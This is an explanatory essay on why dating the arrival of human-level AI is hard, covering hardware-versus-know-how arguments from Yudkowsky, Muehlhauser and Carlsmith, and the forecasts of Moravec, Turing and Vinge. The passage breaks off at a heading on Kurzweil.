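# Why forecasting the timing of AI matching human abilities is hard when progress depends on human know-how

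## Why a date needs more than a hardware forecast

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. People have been forecasting its arrival since the first years of electronic computing. Many of these forecasts estimate how much computing power the human brain uses, then extend the past growth of computing power to find the year in which machines will have as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known forecast of this kind in 1988. A computer as powerful as a brain can't perform intelligently until people know how to program or train it, and nobody has found a dependable way to forecast when they will. The method is still attractive because computing power has grown so regularly.

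Hardware here means the computing power available. Forecasters measure it by speed, by price, or by the total computation used in one training run, the long process in which an AI system learns from data. They count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Speed is given in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A rise from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is four orders of magnitude. Know-how means knowledge of how to build AI: algorithms, training methods, the preparation of data, and the unwritten skill of the people who do the work. Some forecasters try to avoid estimating either hardware or know-how by using a base rate, which is how often, or how soon, something happened in a group of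 comparable past cases.

By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was probably fast enough to match the human brain, but nobody had human-level AI. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) used its preferred method to put the requirement at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He gave a less than 10% chance that the requirement exceeds 10²¹, so Fugaku may have been too slow. More probably, nobody knew how to make the software, or had the much larger amount of computing power needed to train it.

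### Three factors, two of them unknown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, used this gap to argue against hardware forecasts in general. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents the argument as a dialogue with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for roughly what this section calls human-level AI.) He argues that the date depends on the computing power available over time, which people can graph; on the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to quantify; and on how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

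Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computing power that people with knowledge K would need to build human-level AI. The AI becomes possible in the first year in which H(t) is at least as large as R(K(t)). H rises as chips improve, and R falls as knowledge accumulates, because people who understand the problem better can solve it with less computing power. The two lines should therefore cross at some point, and Yudkowsky predicts that they will. The year is harder to predict because people have charted H but not R.

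A very good forecast of H can't make up for vagueness about the rest, because more precision about one factor doesn't shrink the error that comes from another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the decades-long regular growth in the power of computer chips. In the joke, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, it would give no date for the end of the world, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. A forecaster who knew today's value of R but not how fast knowledge grows would have a similar problem, because they would know where the line starts but not its slope.

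At some levels of knowledge, extra computing power barely improves results. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, where the winning entry of 2007 averaged the output of 107 separate models. Researchers at the time had no standard way to improve a single model by using far more computing power. For a team with only that knowledge, the computing power needed for human-level AI might as well have been infinite, and no hardware graph would have shown when that would change.

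Yudkowsky argues against using the brain to measure R. He notes that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and AI systems use energy in very different ways, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. His comparison is probably too harsh, since computation has more to do with thinking than wattage does. Carlsmith makes a milder comparison to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows that this many are enough for a bridge but not how few would do. We might add that the count doesn't show how to build one either.

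This idea predates 2021. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of the field, reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He suspected that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If he was right, hardware had been sufficient since the 1970s and only the know-how was missing.

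### Muehlhauser's version

Luke Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion by surveying forecasting methods in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay for MIRI. He wrote that growth in computing power is fairly predictable, but that AI probably needs fundamental mathematical insights, and forecasting those is like guessing in 1900 when mathematicians would solve each of David Hilbert's 23 open problems. Progress in software seemed irregular to him. With the possible exception of computer chess, he knew of no software trend that had held up over several decades as the hardware trend had.

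One of his examples comes from linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. A forecaster in 1988 who predicted the hardware gains perfectly but assumed no improvement in algorithms would have expected the problem to take about 30 days to solve in 2003. At the same pace of hardware improvement, faster processors alone would not have cut the time to one minute until around 2026, more than two decades after it actually happened.

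Muehlhauser also listed events that could speed up or slow down progress, such as an end to the regular improvement of chips, or a "Sputnik moment" that sets off a race between governments. He concluded in 2013 that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away (before 2043), or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away (after 2113).

These limits are loose, and Muehlhauser said he had not explained the reasoning behind them in detail. An arrival before 2043 would not refute them, because they allow that outcome a probability of almost 70%. They rule out confident versions of two common positions, "soon" and "not for centuries", neither of which was supported by the evidence he had in 2013. The institute later moved toward shorter dates without claiming a better method. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* concerns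 superintelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI. It finds no formal way to calculate a year and describes attempts to equate some amount of computing power with human-level intelligence as almost purely speculative. It still offers a guess that two or five years would not be surprising, but more than twenty would be.

### A worked example

Suppose that, with today's know-how, human-level AI needs 6 orders of magnitude more computing power than is available, and that hardware gains 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. If know-how doesn't improve, the wait is 6 ÷ 0.2, or 30 years. If better know-how also lowers the requirement by a fixed number of orders of magnitude each year, the wait is 6 divided by the sum of the two yearly gains.

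| Gain from know-how (orders of magnitude a year) | Combined gain | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 30 years |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 years |

Every row uses the same hardware forecast. The first 0.1 from know-how shortens the wait by ten years, but shortening it by ten more requires another 0.3. The date is therefore most sensitive to know-how when overall progress is slow.

The date also depends on the size of the gap. At a combined 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, a forecaster who misjudges the gap by 4 orders of magnitude misses the date by about 13 years (4 ÷ 0.3). Carlsmith's range for the brain is that wide, and other estimates spread much further. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, collected several and found that they put the cost of hardware equal to a brain between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour. With prices falling tenfold roughly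 every four years, that spread of about 11.5 orders of magnitude amounts to some 46 years of uncertainty, which Grace called a "half-century long haze". This covers only when the hardware would be affordable and leaves out any uncertainty about software.

The 0.2 is realistic for one kind of hardware progress. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. But AI companies also spend more each year. The group's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) reports that the computing power of the largest language-model training runs grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If know-how contributed nothing, the example's gap would take about 35 years to close at the first rate and under 9 at the second. So forecasting even the predictable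 factor requires forecasting how much companies will be willing to pay.

### Why know-how is hard to measure

Know-how has no natural unit, so it is hard to fill in the missing numbers by measuring it and extending the trend. Researchers usually choose a test, fix a score on it, and record how quickly the computation needed for that score falls. Ho (2024) points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the measured rate may depend on the test and the score. Using that rate to forecast a date is also difficult because AI systems have already reached the scores used, whereas R concerns a level that no AI system had reached when the forecast was made.

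Published estimates vary widely, and some measure different things under the same name. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gathered estimates for language models ranging from about 1.1 times to 300 times less computation each year for the same performance. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets either 16 or 60 from a single dataset, depending on how one combines the trends at different levels of ability. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed and gets 1.6.

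Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In the worked example, with hardware still at 0.2, the wait is 12 years at the lower figure and about 3 at the upper one. Even a careful estimate by someone who has spent years on the question therefore leaves the wait uncertain by a factor of about four.

Forecasting is hard partly because AI companies often don't publish how much computation they used, so researchers fit their trends to a handful of models. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given moment, which he now calls clearly false. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Other know-how is never written down. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in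 small experiments but fail in large ones. The people who run the large experiments learn which ones fail, but outside forecasters mostly don't. Yudkowsky also complains that innovators know things in their labs that an outside forecaster doesn't.

Know-how can also improve in jumps. Muehlhauser cites a single breakthrough that made a method for checking mathematical proofs 20 orders of magnitude more efficient. That is more than three times the gap in the worked example, though the technique was narrow and nobody should expect the same of AI as a whole. Ho discusses more relevant evidence from experiments on several years of language-model design, in which two changes produced most of the gain in efficiency. An average rate drawn through two large steps summarizes past progress fairly, but it gives very little help in predicting when the next step will come.

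### What hardware can still contribute

Grace describes two extremes. In one, the brain uses simple ideas, and human-level AI follows almost as soon as somebody can afford the hardware. In the other, the brain depends on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of computation could replace. Most possibilities lie in between, where having brain-level hardware makes human-level AI more likely but doesn't determine the year it arrives. If that hardware arrives and human-level AI doesn't soon follow, we can rule out the first extreme.

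In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), who helped lead the foundation Open Philanthropy, defended a more ambitious use of hardware estimates. He argued that they can bound a date without pinpointing it, because once even a wasteful method of building very capable AI becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that method or a cheaper one. This use is sound provided that the wasteful method would work, which is again a question about R.

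The main reply to the three-factor argument came from the researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He suggested that know-how may itself follow hardware, because more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and makes computation-hungry methods worth developing. If so, forecasters can learn a good deal about know-how, the factor that seemed to be missing, from a graph of hardware.

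## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec's forecasts grew out of his work on robot vision. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he tried to make a mobile robot steer by camera. He recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) that each picture had about a million points, and that the computer took seconds to go through every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two positions. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers lacked only the right programs, but Moravec thought they were about a million times too slow.

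To better estimate the shortfall, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose function engineers had already reproduced, and he chose the retina.

### From the retina to the brain

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. Its output travels to the brain along the million fibers of the optic nerve. Each fiber carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating a difference in light between neighboring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a movement). Robot vision programs detect edges and movements too, so Moravec could ask how much computing they need for the same output. The calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) has four steps:

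1. Each image requires about a million detections, one per fiber.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

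The first three steps compare things of the same kind and don't depend on how neurons work. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), a discussion published by the same journal, a reader, Paul Hughes, objected that structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the estimate by at least a factor of 100. Moravec answered that he had started from the performance of the whole retina, which already includes whatever its cells do internally.

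The fourth step is much weaker. It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, and nobody had programs for the rest of the brain to compare. The ratio of sizes is also imprecise. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, and a full square centimeter would give a ratio of 30,000. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he scaled by the number of neurons in his 1988 book and got 10¹³ instructions per second. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, which raised the estimate tenfold.

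Anders Sandberg, another commentator, preferred to count neurons. By his figures the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But those ratios give 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is less than Moravec's total. Sandberg also tried counting the signals that pass between small groups of cells in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times more than Moravec. Moravec replied that the retina might do more or less computation for its size than ordinary brain tissue, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

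The estimates from these methods span four orders of magnitude, about as wide as the range Carlsmith gave two decades later. Moravec's own figure comes to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second by Grace's conversion, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. At chess alone, the machine therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two figures consistent.

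Kasparov's match against Deep Blue is a weak check on Moravec's estimate. Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency at chess, and Moravec got the figure of 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was testing. If the brain's computing power were 3 billion MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would be 1/1000, which sounds no less plausible for a game that brains didn't evolve to play. At best, the match suggests that the brain's computing power isn't much less than 3 million MIPS, and even that assumes that Kasparov's way of choosing moves needed at least as much computation as Deep Blue's.

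### From the brain to a date

Moravec then charted the computing power that $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. That amount doubled every two years in the decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected home computers to reach the required 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec chose a price of $1,000 because he thought AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough to imitate a person. But supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

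Moravec's date, the 2020s, is easy to reproduce. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he put the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS. They had to become about a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. Doubling every 18 months gives 2027, while doubling every 12 months gives 2017 and every two years gives 2037.

The same arithmetic shows why Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could be so rough. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at 18 months per doubling, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date only five years too early. Sandberg's figure of 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's, would add ten years, moving the date from the 2020s to the 2030s.

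This tolerance for error depends on how quickly hardware prices fall. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates that they have recently fallen by a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer term. At the slower pace, a tenfold error, which shifted Moravec's date by five years, would shift it by 10 to 16. The tolerance also applies only to forecasts of when the hardware will be available.

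### What the 1988 book predicted

Moravec's first book, *Mind Children* (1988), gave two dates for a computer capable of 10¹³ instructions per second, his estimate for the brain at the time. A $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. (Moravec later remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000.)

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* has an imaginary Moravec announce in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". Several readers thought this unfair. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that it was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence with the two dates and took the book to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book again and found that it predicted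 personal computers with human-equivalent computing power in 40 years, in 2028, and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50 years. The writer Gwern Branwen argued from the 1998 paper that Moravec had predicted only when the hardware would arrive, and that serious research could start once it was cheap. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have updated a wrong argument between 1988 and 1998, as the earlier prediction came to look less likely.

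The critics have the stronger argument. Moravec's 2010 date was for the speed of a supercomputer, and his other writing is hard to reconcile with a forecast of strong AI by then. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he expected another decade of hardware growth to make possible robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. The dates also don't support the idea that he retreated. The date he gave in 1998 for a $1,000 machine was no later than the one he gave in 1988. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold, but prices had fallen faster than he expected.

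Still, Moravec made the misreading easy by often giving a date for hardware as if it were a date for AI. In 1998 alone, he told one commentator that he was working toward "AI around 2020", predicted that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, and wrote in his new book's preface that humanlike competence in $1,000 computers was forty years away. A 1995 *Wired* headline, archived by Elon University, gave his date as 2040. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050.

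| Year of forecast | Instructions per second | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A crash program costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 (paper) | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |
| 1998 (book) | 10¹⁴ | Humanlike competence in a $1,000 computer | About 2038 |
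| 2009 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Over 35 years Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed a hundredfold, but his date for a cheap machine stayed near 2030 for most of that time. The two entries for 1998 are about a decade apart, and that gap is the only allowance for know-how in the table. Moravec got it by imagining four generations of robots, ten years each, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. He based that schedule on hardware too, by matching each animal's brain to the growth of computing power.

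### Why Moravec left out know-how

Moravec treated know-how this way because, he claimed, AI programs had improved at the same pace as researchers' hardware. His examples came mostly from machine vision. With 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line on a mottled background. With 10 MIPS it could follow complicated gray patches, as cruise missiles did, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Moravec expected a rough sense of three-dimensional space at 1,000 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS a robot should be able to find objects in clutter in real time, because programs could already do it in about an hour at 10 MIPS.

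Reading and speech showed the same pattern. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS. They relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, newer programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which understood any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry, and it had learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

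Moravec's best evidence comes from 1960 to 1990, when a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, even though computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. The power available to each program stayed flat because research budgets per machine fell as fast as prices. Moravec notes that AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Progress in those decades was disappointing. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and by 1998 computers could recognize speech and robots could drive across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

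Thirty years of work on 1-MIPS machines produced less than we would expect if only a lack of ideas had been holding AI back. But researchers were also learning in that time, and some of what they learned may have become useful only when faster machines arrived. In one of Moravec's own examples, reading programs went from hand-built detectors to learned ones as the hardware improved, so we can't tell from the record how much either change would have achieved alone.

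The economist Robin Hanson raised a more damaging objection in the commentary. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess, which they thought were limited by computing power, and had worked on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, Moravec had taken his examples from the fields where hardware mattered most, and those examples gave no reason to expect the rest of AI to advance with hardware too. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether something other than hardware might then set the pace for acquiring that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but maintained that, under the conditions at the time, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

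Hanson also asked whether AI would speed up if funders fired most of the researchers and gave their computers to the rest. Moravec worked this out with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer whose power doubles every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so they finish in year 20. If the funders fire half of them and double everyone else's computing power, the rest finish in year 19. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough power in year 14, but Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, however fast their machines. His model therefore also requires a certain number of discoveries, and he had no estimate of how many. Hanson pointed out that the model needed that estimate, along with the cost of each trial.

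Moravec estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress. He concluded that the amount of trial and error was feasible. But this upper limit is so large that it barely helps predict whether the search will take ten years or two hundred.

Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, offered Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. The project had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little. Duch argued that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most of the field believed. He noted that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's and can't reach human intelligence, and he estimated that AI researchers had been short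 of computing power by a factor of a hundred million.

The same disagreement returned in 2021, after Shulman suggested that know-how follows hardware. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether scaling up a chatbot like ELIZA, which produced canned replies in the 1960s, could ever make it competitive with the language model GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each method benefits from extra computing power only up to a limit, and that new methods raise the limit. Moravec therefore had to assume that somebody would always find the next method before the last one reached its limit, because otherwise performance would stop rising with hardware.

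### How the hardware forecast turned out

*Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by 2010. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured a speed over 10¹³ operations per second.

Grace found in 2015 that prices for cheap machines were still close to the trend in Moravec's graph. Extending the graph gave a price of about $1 for each billion FLOP per second, and Grace estimated the actual price at $3. Moravec had already become less optimistic. He wrote in 2009 that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, partly because he thought the fall in costs had slowed.

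AI Impacts estimated that a dollar bought between 0.3 billion and 30 billion FLOP per second of cheap hardware in 2017. At those prices, Moravec's estimate for the brain, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, cost between $1,000 and $100,000. In 2020 Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a video game graphics card with about that peak speed, at a list price of $699. Including the rest of the computer, the total was $1,000 or a little more, close to Moravec's $1,000 target at the start of the decade he had named.

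Moravec was less accurate about memory. He thought that computers would keep about one megabyte for each MIPS, as they always had, and that the brain had a similar ratio. A machine matching the brain would therefore need 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth of that.

By 2017, nobody could say whether hardware had matched the actual brain. AI Impacts used a much larger estimate of the brain's computing power than Moravec's, 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, based on how fast the brain passes signals around. It also allowed a much higher price of about $2.6 million, the cost of paying a person $100 an hour over a computer's three-year life. It gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. The choice of price matters as much as the estimate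 of the brain's computing power. Grace, using a threshold of about $1 million, got a date more than a decade earlier than Moravec from nearly the same graph.

### The forecast as of late 2026

Moravec's reputation has recovered because very capable AI arrived in the 2020s, in the form of language models that can reason and write software. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls his 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) describes an interview that Moravec, now retired and in poor health, gave for a profile in *New York* magazine. Asked whether his prediction still held, he said that things were more or less on track and wouldn't take that long.

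Moravec deserves credit for his hardware estimate and for insisting that hardware mattered when McCarthy and most of the field disagreed. The systems that succeeded needed far more computing power than a 1-MIPS machine could provide.

But Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and training a modern AI model takes far more computation than running it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moravec's $1,000 machine, at 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, would have needed about 21,000 years to do this. Moravec did foresee separate machines for training. His 1998 paper describes factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, that would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every robot. A machine of that size would still have needed about 21 years to train GPT-4.

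Moravec greatly underestimated the computation required, but he also greatly underestimated what people would pay for it, and the extra spending made up the difference. When the commentator David Villa asked why nobody would pay for a supercomputer devoted to AI, Moravec said that the investment would have to be at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw the need. He allowed that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would decide to give its researchers far more computing power. Microsoft later built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and the leading companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. Underestimating the computation made Moravec's date too early, and underestimating the spending made it too late. The two errors roughly cancelled, which he could not have predicted from the retina calculation.

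He was also wrong about the method. According to Infobae, Moravec expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules, each for a particular ability. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks a few meters from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon, and Moravec thought they were a dead end. Today's language models are neural networks. This supports one part of his argument, that with enough hardware somebody will find a way, even if the forecaster can't say which, but it doesn't show that somebody had to find one in the 2020s.

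The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec expected. His schedule had robots moving and perceiving like a lizard by about 2010, with humanlike reasoning last, around 2040. Language models were reasoning and writing programs by the mid-2020s, while robots still struggled with ordinary physical tasks. This order fits better with Moravec's well-known observation that abstract reasoning is easier for computers than the perception and movement that a one-year-old manages without effort.

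## Turing, Vinge and Kurzweil: forecasts that allowed for software

Moravec expected know-how to keep pace with hardware, so he never estimated it separately. Other well-known forecasters treated it as a separate problem. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, estimated how much labor the programming would take and proposed a way to avoid most of it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied on hardware trends and later named software as the strongest reason to doubt his forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected scientists to find the missing design by scanning the brain.

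### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ bits of memory to play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

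Turing's forecast set a much lower bar than human-level AI. An interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, so the machine only had to lower interrogators' accuracy part of the way from 100% to 50% in a short conversation.

Turing based the figure of 10⁹ bits on a rough estimate of the brain's storage. Published estimates ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favored the low end and thought most of the space held visual memories, with very little left for the higher kinds of thinking. By his count, 10⁹ bits was half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he used held about 165,000 bits, but he thought 10⁷ was already practicable. He was right to expect computers to reach 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. A well-equipped home computer had about that much working memory in 2000.

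But 10⁹ bits was probably too few. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, consists of 175 billion learned numbers, which take up nearly 3 × 10¹² bits at the usual precision. Turing was further off on speed. The parts of a 1950 computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he concluded that machines probably didn't need to be any faster. But he was comparing one part with one cell, and the brain's cells all work at the same time. Kurzweil later put their number at 100 billion, so a thousandfold advantage for each part falls far short of matching the whole brain.

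Turing expected engineers to provide adequate machines and thought that the main problem was programming. He produced roughly a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, filling 10⁹ bits would take a million working days, so he estimated that about sixty people could do it by working steadily for fifty years, provided that they never threw anything away.

That is about 3,000 years of one person's work, which a company with 3,000 programmers could do in a year. If labor had been the obstacle, somebody could have finished well before 2000, but nobody did because nobody knew what the programmers should write.

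Turing thought that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He noted that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and he suggested programming only a child's mind and teaching it the rest. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This would work like evolution but faster, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that fixes it. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

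With a child machine, the date depends much more on how many designs people must try before one learns well than on how many digits they must write. Turing gave no figure for the number of designs. He assumed the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast, and that the only satisfactory test was to wait until the end of the century and try the experiment.

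No program met Turing's forecast by 2000. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the test by fooling 33% of its judges in five-minute conversations. This fits Turing's wording, 14 years late, but the program was far from human-level AI. Kurzweil had a $20,000 bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and Integral Options (2014) reported that he did not think the chatbot had won it for him.

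### Vinge's range and his later doubts

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast the creation of intelligence greater than a person's, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. He thought it might come from computers, networks, links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years.

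Vinge based the range largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's own range. But he also expected software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain only late in the workshop's range, his dates left no time for those false starts.

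In 1993, Vinge's main account of how his forecast could fail was also about hardware. Some workshop participants suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If so, he thought, hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because designing new chips had become too complex.

In a 2003 annotation to *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Vinge wrote that he had missed the strongest argument against his forecast, which was that even with enough raw computing power, people "may not be able to organize the parts to behave in a superhuman way". In that scenario, software projects would grow until engineers could no longer manage them, and nobody would learn enough from biology to teach or grow machines instead.

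He summed up this possibility in a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of software rises in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware improves a millionfold, from 10⁶ units to 10¹², the logarithm goes from 6 to 12, so software's maximum effectiveness only doubles. Making it ten times what it was at 10⁶ units would take 10⁶⁰ units. Hardware that doubles on a regular schedule would then add the same small amount to software's maximum effectiveness each year, and software would fall further and further behind hardware.

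Vinge had no measurements to support this law, but he still called the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable. Muehlhauser cited the 2003 note in his essay for MIRI as evidence that hardware trends aren't enough, but the concession in that note didn't change Vinge's dates. Vinge had identified a factor that could delay the event indefinitely, but he had no way to estimate the delay. He suggested watching large software projects and attempts to apply biological ideas to large networks of processors. The second is a fair description of the neural networks that later succeeded.

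### Kurzweil's curve

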